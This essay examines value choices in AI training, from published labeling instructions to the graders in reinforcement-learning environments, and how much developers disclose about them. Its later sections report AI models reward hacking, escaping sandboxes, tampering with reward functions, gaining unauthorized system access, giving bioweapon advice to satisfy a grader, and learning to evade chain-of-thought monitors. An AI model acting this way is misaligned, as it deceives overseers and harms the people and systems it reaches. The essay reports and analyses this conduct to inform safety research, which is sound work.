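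The two documents covered different products, and Meta could have changed its policy in between. It could also have argued that writing such a paragraph on request differs from endorsing it, a distinction like the one OpenAI drew in 2023 between describing an argument for slavery and making one. But someone who had read only the Llama 2 categories would probably have expected a refusal. The published category named only the subject. People outside Meta could not object to what the company allowed a chatbot to say about it until Reuters obtained the internal standards, which included an example.

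## Where the same choices sit in an agent's training environment

The labelers who rated answers for ChatGPT and Llama 2 judged text, but an agent also takes actions, such as looking up orders, editing files and sending money. Its final message may be polite even if it made a bad decision several steps earlier. Developers train agents largely in simulated settings, where a program or another model scores what the agent did. Somebody still has to decide what deserves a high score, but often writes that decision into software instead of instructions to labelers.

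Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter that the research group Epoch AI published in early 2026. They describe an environment as the set of actions an agent can take, plus the context that determines what those actions do, such as a file system or a copy of a website. A task adds a prompt with an objective and a grader that scores how well the agent met it. The developer runs many attempts and updates the model to make successful strategies more likely. The score often comes directly from a rule that somebody wrote for one task, whereas in RLHF it came from a reward model fitted to labelers' comparisons.

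### The parts of an environment

In an environment for training a customer-service agent, the agent might have to handle a refund request from an online shopper whose kettle arrived broken. Each part of this environment can contain a value choice, and for each part, an earlier labeling instruction served a similar purpose.

| Part | A value choice it can contain | A comparable labeling instruction |
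|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | Whether to get the customer what she is owed or keep the shop's costs down | Follow the user's intention (OpenAI, 2022) |
| Starting state | Which country's consumer law applies | Don't assume that "football" means American football (OpenAI, 2022) |
| Tools | Whether the agent can ask anyone for help | Don't reward an assistant for pretending it can ask a colleague (Anthropic, 2022) |
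| Simulated user | How much the customer minds waiting or answering questions | Pick the output you would rather receive from a customer assistant (OpenAI, 2022) |
| Grader | Whether anything besides the refund counts | Usually rank truthful and harmless outputs above more helpful ones (OpenAI, 2022) |
| Penalties | How many points a privacy violation costs | Give a summary with an invented detail at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy (OpenAI, 2020) |
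| Stopping rule | Whether a question to the manager pauses the attempt or ends it | Ask for clarification if an instruction is too confusing (OpenAI, 2022) |

Barber and Denain don't discuss penalties or stopping rules, and real environments may handle them differently. But an agent that can take many steps needs a point where it has to stop, and a developer that cares how the agent finishes a task needs a way to penalize bad conduct.

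The choice of tools can matter more than anything in the prompt. Anthropic's 2022 assistant had no colleague to ask, but the builder of an environment can give an agent one. An agent without a tool for asking can't practice asking, even if its developer has published a principle in favor of it. If the agent can find an order only by opening the customer's whole file, every successful attempt will include reading that file.

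A simulated user, usually another model, takes over some of the labeler's role. Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments where the agent and a user exchange several messages. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) give the example of a request for a change that reaches the agent through a copy of Slack halfway through a programming task. In the refund environment, someone has to decide how patient the customer is. If she gets angry at every question and the grader counts her satisfaction, the agent will learn to guess instead of asking.

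The stopping rule can have the same effect by accident. OpenAI's labelers could reward a request for clarification without knowing what the user would have answered, because they were judging a single output. But an environment has to supply an answer or end the attempt. If the builder never wrote a reply from the manager, an agent that asks will never complete the refund.

### A refund task with two graders

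Suppose the customer gives her order number, and the order page shows everything the agent needs. In one attempt, the agent opens that page, then reads the customer's full file, including her home address and past complaints, and the files of two other people with the same surname. It then sends the refund. In another, it opens only the order page and asks the manager for permission to send the refund. The attempt ends with that request, so the customer doesn't get her money.

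Grader A gives 1 for a completed refund and 0 for anything else. Grader B also gives 1 for a completed refund, but subtracts 0.5 if the agent opened records it didn't need. It gives 0.6 to an attempt that ends with the agent asking for permission.

| Attempt | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund after reading unnecessary files | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asks permission and doesn't finish | 0 | 0.6 |

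The agent's actions are the same in both columns, but the ranking reverses. Under B, the request for permission scores higher than the first attempt whenever the penalty for needless access and the score for asking add up to more than 1. If the penalty were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first attempt would score 0.7 and rank higher again.

Barber and Denain mention GRPO, a training algorithm that learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, it measures how far each attempt's score $r_i$ lies from the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $s$:

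$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

If these were the only two attempts, the first would get +1 and the second −1 under Grader A, and these values would be reversed under Grader B. The raw scores differ by only 0.1 under B, compared with 1 under A, but the algorithm updates the model just as strongly in the opposite direction. Real groups contain more attempts, which would change these values, but a small adjustment to a penalty can still reverse what the model learns from a pair of attempts.

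An agent that opens only the order page and sends the refund gets 1 from either grader. This is clearly the best result under B, but under A it ties with the attempt in which the agent read three people's files. Grader A doesn't directly reward snooping, but it doesn't penalize it either, so if opening more files sometimes helps the agent finish, training will encourage the habit.

The 0.6 is a value choice too. If a failed attempt scores 0, an agent that puts its chance of completing a refund properly below 60% will score better on average by asking. Raising the number to 0.9 would train an agent to ask unless it was at least 90% sure. A customer waiting for a refund on a kettle might prefer the lower figure, while someone whose bank is about to move her savings would probably want the higher one.

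Under OpenAI's 2022 trade-off rule, the ranking would depend on whether a labeler thought reading the files was only "slightly" harmful. Whoever wrote Grader B settled that question for every attempt by choosing 0.5.

### Value choices in code

A program also needs a definition of "records it didn't need". The simplest method is to compare the files the agent opened with a list the task's author wrote. If the list contains only the order page, an agent that opens the customer's file to check for earlier fraud loses half a point, although some shops would want that check. A labeler who came across this case could have raised it in OpenAI's chat room, but the program subtracts the half point and no one may ever look at the attempt.

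Code, however, is exact, so anyone with Grader B and a log of the agent's actions could recalculate the score and get the same result, whereas InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another. An outsider could also change the penalty and see which attempts would swap ranks. But fewer people can read a grader than a page of English, and even those who can won't learn from the number 0.5 why its author chose it.

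Some graders are less rigid. Barber and Denain note that a grader can be a language model that judges the attempt against a rubric. The rubric then serves nearly the same purpose as labeling instructions, and the model has to interpret phrases like "respects the customer's privacy", as labelers had to interpret their instructions. To know what such a grader rewards, an outsider would need to know both the rubric and which model applied it.

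Grading code can also leave out qualities that are hard to test. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task may pass the tests, but some are better designed than others. A grader that only runs the tests gives all of these solutions the same score. OpenAI's labelers in 2020 could at least consider such qualities.

### Who builds the environments

Barber and Denain found four kinds of environment builders: specialized startups, older data companies, the developers' own staff, and software companies that help build environments around their products. The older data companies, such as Surge and Mercor, used to sell mainly human-labeled data. Scale AI, which supplied labelers for OpenAI's early experiments, has largely left this market. According to Kourabi and Patel, several developers mostly stopped hiring it after Meta absorbed most of the company, because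 they didn't want Meta to see what data they requested.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Nearly all were early-stage companies with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Software engineers build the setting, while doctors, lawyers, accountants and other contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. These contractors can have more influence than the labelers of 2022, who applied definitions OpenAI had written. An accountant who writes a rubric for a tax task may be deciding how aggressively an agent should look for deductions.

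Barber and Denain report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, although a complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. They also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

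The market has continued to grow. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, July 2026) reported that the investors in one environment company included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

InstructGPT's labelers worked from a shared set of instructions, but an agent's training can involve thousands of tasks, each with its own grader. Kourabi and Patel write that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train one model. With so many tasks, no single document is likely to show how a developer wants an agent to weigh speed against caution. One grader could even reward an agent for asking permission while another gives it nothing for doing the same.

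Some people set these standards without knowing it. To explain how developers probably produce programming tasks in bulk, Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that began with about 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub. An automated process kept 21,336 in which at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed after it, without anything else breaking. The tests then became the graders, but the programmers who wrote them wanted to catch bugs in their own software and had no reason to check whether an AI agent would delete someone's files along the way.

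### How buyers check quality

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the grader without doing the task, as the most important sign of quality. One founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of revision. The interviews show that reward hacking worries the industry, but the interviewees didn't say how often it happens. Barber and Denain add that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year.

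Buyers also want tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

These checks would not reveal the value choice in the refund task. One interviewee defined a sound grader as one where "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". Grader A meets that standard because it gives 1 only if the customer gets her refund. An agent that reads other people's files isn't exploiting the grader, so a quality inspector who looked only for cheating would not object. The developer might drop the task once most attempts succeed, even though the agent still reads those files.

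Vendors may not know what effect their choices have. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much to collect good attempts for a model to imitate. A developer that collected successful attempts with Grader A could end up teaching a model to copy the unnecessary file searches directly. Kourabi and Patel add that developers buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models, so a choice made for one agent can also affect later ones.

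The same choice can also reach competing companies. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, published in the autumn of 2026, describes American vendors that sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, to Chinese developers. A vendor that sells a copy of PowerPoint, for example, may include a rubric for judging slides, perhaps written by management consultants. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they expect them to work. The consultants' taste in slides could influence models in both countries.

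A developer can prevent this by paying for exclusive use, which costs four or five times as much, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain. Some developers build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Both arrangements give the developer more control over the value choices but may also give it more reason to keep them secret.

### What the training prompt permits

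A developer that can't fix every weakness in a grader has to decide what to tell the agent about exploiting those that remain. This decision can affect the model's behavior well beyond the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) follows up a finding that Anthropic published in November 2025. According to the paper, Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit graders went on to misbehave more broadly, but not if the training prompt presented exploitation as acceptable.

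Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems. They deliberately made the tests wrong, so that the model could earn a reward by exploiting the grader but not by solving the problem as described. They then put the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague and gain a larger role. The researchers averaged ten measures of such misconduct, with higher scores for worse behavior.

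When the prompt did not give permission, the models that learned to exploit the grader had misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, the researchers added wording to the prompt such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also exploited the grader, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to exploit it. Each condition had only five training runs, and all runs used the same base model.

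A likely explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. A model that is told not to cheat but is rewarded for cheating may then learn to be the sort of assistant that breaks rules. Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to take the same actions, so they don't break any rule.

Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the permission earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploitation as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. After this training, the model produced favorable statements about exploitation. After reinforcement learning without permission in the prompt, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents. Similar messages had opposite effects depending on whether they were in the documents or the prompt, so someone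 who knew only that a developer regarded exploitation as acceptable during training could have made the wrong prediction about its model.

Other results are less encouraging for inoculation prompting. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to exploit the grader to an instruction not to. The model learned to exploit the grader under all six, and did so soonest when the prompt encouraged it. Permitting the exploit had no clear benefit, and on two tests the worst misconduct came from models trained with inoculation prompts. But the team used a much smaller model and ran each version only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. They also used a setting that limited how far the model could drift from its starting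 point, and their later experiments suggested that this may have reduced misconduct in general.

Forbidding exploitation isn't a dependable solution either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploitation but did not prevent it.

The exact wording of a training prompt can matter as much as its general message, at least when a model learns by imitating example answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on mathematical examples in which the user was always right, which tends to produce sycophancy. Telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the method much less effective. In another paper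 with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues studied models trained to write insecure code. Prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented wider misconduct, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. A developer that paraphrased its training prompts for publication could therefore omit a word that affected how the model behaved.

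Companies that build on a model may also need to know what its training prompts permitted. According to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), misconduct that inoculation prompting has suppressed can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity in the model's internal activity predicted this return better than similarity in wording or meaning. That result comes from two behaviors in one family of models and doesn't establish a cause. If it holds more widely, a company couldn't rule out a problem just by comparing its prompt with a published one. Publishing the training prompts would also help people who wanted to bring the misconduct back.

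## What developers now disclose about training environments

Developers have published several facts about the environments they train their agents in, including some that reflect badly on the developers. Most of these facts concern security and faulty graders. Developers rarely publish what a grader is meant to reward, and the broadest measure of their openness doesn't require it.

### What the Transparency Index measures

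The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a developer could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, assessed 13 companies.

Thirty-four of the indicators are "upstream", meaning they concern the data, labor, computing power and other resources that go into a model. One of them, "Instructions for data generation", covers the instructions a developer gives for producing each of its five largest sources of new human-generated data. The InstructGPT appendix is roughly the kind of document this indicator covers, although the appendix is about evaluations instead of training.

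None of the 34 indicators mentions training environments or graders, although Wan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning and similar ways of generating data are shifting attention away from internet text. Some of their indicators could cover parts of an environment. For example, if an accountant writes a rubric for a tax task, the guidance she received would arguably count as instructions for data generation. But the indicator for those instructions covers only the largest sources by volume, so it could miss a one-page rubric even if that rubric determines the score of every attempt at a task.

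A grader written in code fits the indicators even less well, because it isn't a source of data in the usual sense. Another indicator covers the learning objective at each stage of training. A developer might satisfy it by saying that it uses reinforcement learning to help agents complete customer-service tasks. That description would fit both graders in the refund example, although only one penalized the agent for reading strangers' files.

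Companies can also earn points for publishing which behaviors they permit, restrict and prohibit, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A company could therefore get a high total without disclosing any of its graders, and publishing all of them might add few points.

### The lower scores of 2025

The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Some of the largest developers lost many points:

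| Company | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | −5 | The Index team |
| Google | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | −37 | The Index team |

These score changes don't measure openness alone, because the team changed the indicators for the first time in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team added topics and set stricter requirements for several existing ones, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information.

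The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024, companies used these reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. When a company didn't submit a report in 2025, the team had to rely on public information.

But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still among the three highest scorers.

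Companies were least open about upstream matters. The four that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many upstream points as the other nine, possibly because a bank can refuse to buy a model until it gets the documents it wants, while someone using a free chatbot has little leverage. If so, buyers of agents may be better placed than the public to ask about graders.

The Index describes disclosure before 2026. Stanford CRFM (2025) assessed models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4. For later models, readers have to turn to the companies' own publications.

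### What system cards describe

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, risks and testing. In its 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach the models to produce a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI adds that the models can reason about its safety policies when given a potentially unsafe request.

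A reader learns the training method and one of its aims from this, but to find the value choices, they would also need to know what tasks the models practiced and how OpenAI scored them. Suppose a model learned to reason about a policy on medical advice. The card's description of the method is consistent with a grader that rewarded the model for refusing whenever the policy was unclear, and also with one that rewarded it for finding the most helpful answer the policy allowed.

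System cards give more detail about how finished models behave than about their training environments. Anthropic's cards have described models that interpreted evidence to suit themselves or took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing during a business evaluation after describing it as unethical. A grader that counted only profit could have encouraged this, but so could many other parts of training, and the behavior alone doesn't reveal the cause.

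### Anthropic's faulty environments

Anthropic published a much more detailed account of its environments after a series of incidents. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

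Anthropic told reporters that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It built a classifier to detect escape attempts and adapted it for training so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. The pauses therefore concerned what an agent could reach during training, and Anthropic didn't present them as a change in what its graders should reward.

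Anthropic has disclosed that in February 2026 it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview because the model was exploiting its graders. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did include one.

The model also added too many disclaimers and caveats, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. As with InstructGPT's hedging, this happened because the developer had rewarded expressions of doubt.

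Correcting this involves a value choice, since someone has to decide how much doubt an honest answer should express. A patient who asks whether two medicines interact may want to know about rare exceptions, while a cook who asks whether oil can replace butter probably doesn't. Anthropic says it changed the environments so the model wouldn't learn the habit again. Outsiders would need the wording of the reward and its weight relative to other rewards to know what Anthropic now considers honest.

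### The April freeze

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them.

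| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What would help outsiders judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty environments | It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix | The total, and the number with each type of fault |
| Design rules | Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification | The specification |
| Human review | Reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings | The criteria for dismissing one |
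| Approval | Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return to training | The questions reviewers answer |

The specification is the most interesting item for anyone looking for a successor to the old labeling instructions, because it means Anthropic has at least one set of rules that governs all of its thousands of graders. But the specification may have little to do with values, since Anthropic's only example of what the overhaul introduced is a technical safeguard against training on the chain of thought. For instance, the specification might require every grader to record its score in the same format without stating whether an agent should ask permission before it spends a customer's money.

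Anthropic's list of faults is similarly limited. It covers reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, all of which prevent a grader from measuring what its author intended. A reviewer who checked only for these faults would have approved Grader A in the refund task.

The company is unusually candid about the weaknesses of its review process. It reports that some flawed environments stayed in training too long because warnings were dismissed, and that its monitors missed others entirely. The decision to dismiss a warning can depend on the reviewer's values. Suppose an automatic monitor flags an agent for deleting a failing test from a program. One reviewer might see cheating, while another might think the test was out of date and the agent was right to remove it.

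### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with exploitable graders to find out what its checks had prevented. Models had exploited some of these graders in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others vulnerable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

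The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that these environments caused much of the change, but weaker evidence about normal training, which mixes flawed environments with a larger number of sound ones. The test model may also have behaved differently than it would have on real systems, because another language model simulated the results of all its actions. Outsiders can read about the experiment, but they would need the 80 environments to repeat it. They faced no such barrier with the comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022.

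In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports searching about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search was about security, but a developer with such records could also count how often its agents ask permission or open files they don't need, and check how those attempts scored. It could publish the totals without releasing any environment.

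The assessment also shows how hard it can be to trace behavior to its source. Anthropic searched its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series for the cause of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown when it uploaded a malicious software package to a public website, but found no single root cause. Transcripts from training also contained biased reasoning, but the rate didn't rise as training continued, which suggests that the training environments were not directly rewarding it. Since Anthropic couldn't find the cause with full access, outsiders shouldn't expect published graders to explain everything a model does.

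Anthropic found that adding more "alignment training environments" reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. These environments are meant to improve a model's conduct, so they probably contain some of the company's most deliberate value choices. One such environment might reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, or for stopping on discovering that a target is real. A critic would need to see some of the tasks and the conduct they reward to argue with those choices.

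METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, will get more access than the public. It has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and permission to talk to employees who can share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which comes from an evaluation, not from training. Readers can use it to check Anthropic's description of what the model did, but not to learn what conduct its training had rewarded.

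### OpenAI's rule about graders

OpenAI disclosed that graders in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models had accidentally had access to the models' chain of thought. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The reviewer, who drew on discussions with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

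On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published draft guidelines for its training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but says it is still working towards full safety cases.

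The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it. This is a recommendation, and some current graders may not follow it.

Under this rule, OpenAI gives up some control over an agent's apparent motives to keep the agent's reasoning informative. Suppose the refund agent decides to look up a neighbor's address, but the file fails to open and the agent then sends the refund correctly. A grader that could read the agent's reasoning could lower its score for that decision. Under OpenAI's rule, the grader would see only a failed attempt to open a file, which might have been a mistake. Other developers might weigh this tradeoff differently, and they can dispute the rule because OpenAI has published it.

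OpenAI also recommends adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit their environments. Inoculation prompting instead permits such exploits, so the public can compare two approaches to the same problem. But people would need to know the size of the penalties to judge how severe OpenAI's approach is. An agent might still gain from cheating if the penalty is small, or avoid trying unusual but legitimate solutions if it is large.

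### Who would read a safety case

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 gives further details of the guidelines. A team member who didn't write the safety case would look for gaps in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the training run. OpenAI would give internal oversight bodies access to the case, and auditors enough access to verify it.

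This process could expose a questionable value choice, especially if the dissenter examined individual graders. But under the guidelines, the safety case is mainly for people inside the company or working with it. OpenAI promises the public only that, after investigating serious misalignment incidents, it will publish its conclusions and the changes it has made.

If developers mainly disclose what they learn from incidents, the public will hear most about graders that failed. A grader that works as intended is unlikely to cause an incident, even if many people would object to what it rewards. For example, a developer might train a shopping agent to choose the cheapest product regardless of how the manufacturer treats its workers. The agent would do what its developer wanted, so no investigation would reveal the choice.

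Statements about security can also make developers seem more open than they are, because they often use "environment" to mean the computers that run training. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that many workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. This has no bearing on how a grader scores an agent.

The latest of these statements, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dates from 18 November. OpenAI writes that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and a safety review before a model can advance from research to use by employees and then by customers. It also thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This discloses something about an agent's tools, since an agent trained this way can't practice searching the live web or contacting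 a real person. But OpenAI presents this restriction as a way to contain the model, and readers can't infer from it what reward the agent gets for using its remaining tools well.

### Published rubrics and environments

Some developers have published the standards themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI printed several of its rubrics in an appendix to *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name. To grade responses to open-ended requests, which have no answer a program can check, a version of the model compared them in pairs against these rubrics.

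Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. Of two stricter rubrics, one prohibits opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other prohibits explaining why the response is good. Readers can easily identify the value choices in these rubrics. For instance, Moonshot wanted a clear, single answer when a user expects the model to choose, while another developer might prefer the model to set out the options and let the user decide.

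Moonshot's researchers also warned that their rubrics may favor responses that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, because the rubrics discourage hedging and reward decisive answers. InstructGPT and Anthropic's honesty reward had the opposite problem. If Kimi K2 firmly recommends one of two job offers, the user can find a likely explanation in the report.

The appendix doesn't fully describe what Moonshot rewarded. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request, and the grader's weighting of the criteria was not fully fixed. The printed rubrics also concern conversation. A rule against flattery is useful in a chatbot, but it doesn't help predict whether an agent will open a customer's file without a good reason.

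NVIDIA has disclosed more for agents. In December 2025 it released Nemotron 3 Nano, a model anyone can download, along with training data, ready-made training environments, and NeMo Gym, a software library for building and running such environments. Developers who publish a model's weights don't usually disclose this much. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release weights, but they scored only 32 and 26 in the 2025 Index.

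Outsiders who have an environment's code can inspect the grader, run an agent in the environment and check which attempts earn a reward. They would still need to know whether the release included every environment used to train the model and how often each was used, since a grader used in half of training matters more than one used in a handful of tasks.

Outsiders with enough computing power could also change a penalty, train a second model and compare the two. They could not run this test on InstructGPT's order of priorities.

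## Whether the early practice is a sound precedent

Between 2019 and 2023, developers published very different amounts of guidance, and much of it covered only part of what labelers did.

| Case | Who wrote the guidance | Complete or excerpt | What it governed | Labels released | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | Researchers | Complete, without the example comparisons | Training | Many | That no line penalized copying |
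| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers | Excerpt | Training, with a separate rubric for evaluation | 64,832 comparisons | How labelers weighed coverage against accuracy |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Researchers | Excerpt, with a link to the full text | Final evaluations | No | Whether the priorities were clear |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researchers, who left the main terms to labelers | Apparently complete | Training | Yes | What labelers rewarded in practice |
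| LaMDA, 2022 | Researchers | Complete | Training and evaluation | No | Whether sample answers followed the rules |
| Sparrow, 2022 | Researchers | Complete list of rules | Training and evaluation | None known | How violations counted against popular answers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Researchers | Summary | Training | No | When safety overrode helpfulness |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | Excerpt | Training | No | Whether OpenAI intended a particular refusal |

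None of these cases let an outsider trace a value choice from the written guidance to the finished model. OpenAI's 2019 project and Anthropic's assistant came closest, because their developers released both training guidance and labels. Outsiders had neither the training guidance nor the labels for InstructGPT, probably the best-known case.

The argument for treating the practice as a precedent runs as follows:

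1. The labeling instructions recorded value choices.
2. Publication let outsiders examine and dispute those choices.
3. Training environments contain choices of the same kind.
4. Developers should therefore disclose a comparable amount about their environments.

Nobody seems to have made this argument explicitly in print. Lambert comes closest in *Lecture 8* of his online course on RLHF, where he explains that people outside a lab normally never see the detailed instructions for labelers and can't check whether a trained model reflects them. He applies this point to preference data but not to environments. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to document reward functions, but presents it as a supplement to existing documentation for datasets and models rather than a continuation of published labeling instructions.

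### What the instructions recorded

The instructions contained value choices, such as ranking a summary's overall impression above its accuracy. They don't show whether a model learned those choices.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to find out what a reward model has learned. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers. The researchers train the first model to write rubrics that lead the second to the same verdicts as the reward model. The resulting rubrics are a readable approximation of the reward model's preferences.

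Sodhi and colleagues examined the rubrics of two reward models. The first model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric favored concrete products such as code and lists, even with minor inaccuracies, and answers that accepted the user's premise. The second was trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its rubric put more emphasis on accuracy and brief refusals. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their preferences may not explain the whole difference. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the first group's preferences could make a model more likely to flatter users, which OpenAI doesn't want.

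A written instruction can therefore be a poor guide to what training rewards, because both the labelers and the reward model can change its meaning. A grader written in code is less open to such changes, so in this respect outsiders would learn more from a published grader than they did from published labeling instructions.

### Coyne's three roles for labelers

Coyne makes the most detailed criticism of InstructGPT's wording, arguing that developers rarely make clear what labelers' judgments are for. He distinguishes three roles, and a labeler deciding whether a joke about a religion is too offensive for a chatbot to tell would approach the question differently in each.

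If the labeler's role is *extension*, she should answer as the designers would. They hire her because they don't have time to judge every joke themselves, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. It makes sense for them to test candidates against their own answers and reject those who differ too much.

If a labeler's role is to provide evidence, she tells the designers something they may not know, such as whether people in her community would find a joke offensive or whether an answer to a factual question is true. Designers who ignore her without a good reason are ignoring evidence. They should choose labelers for their knowledge or, to learn what a whole population thinks, choose a representative group.

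A labeler whose role is *authority* helps decide what the chatbot may say. Coyne compares such labelers to a "mini-legislature". Their decisions count because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to defer to them, even if it thinks they are wrong. They needn't agree with one another, and a developer that removed dissenters would undermine the reason for consulting them.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected labelers who agreed with them. But the researchers instructed labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Some labelers might have applied OpenAI's policy, others their community's standards, and others their own. This could cause what Coyne calls "fragmentation", where the labels mix answers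 to different questions.

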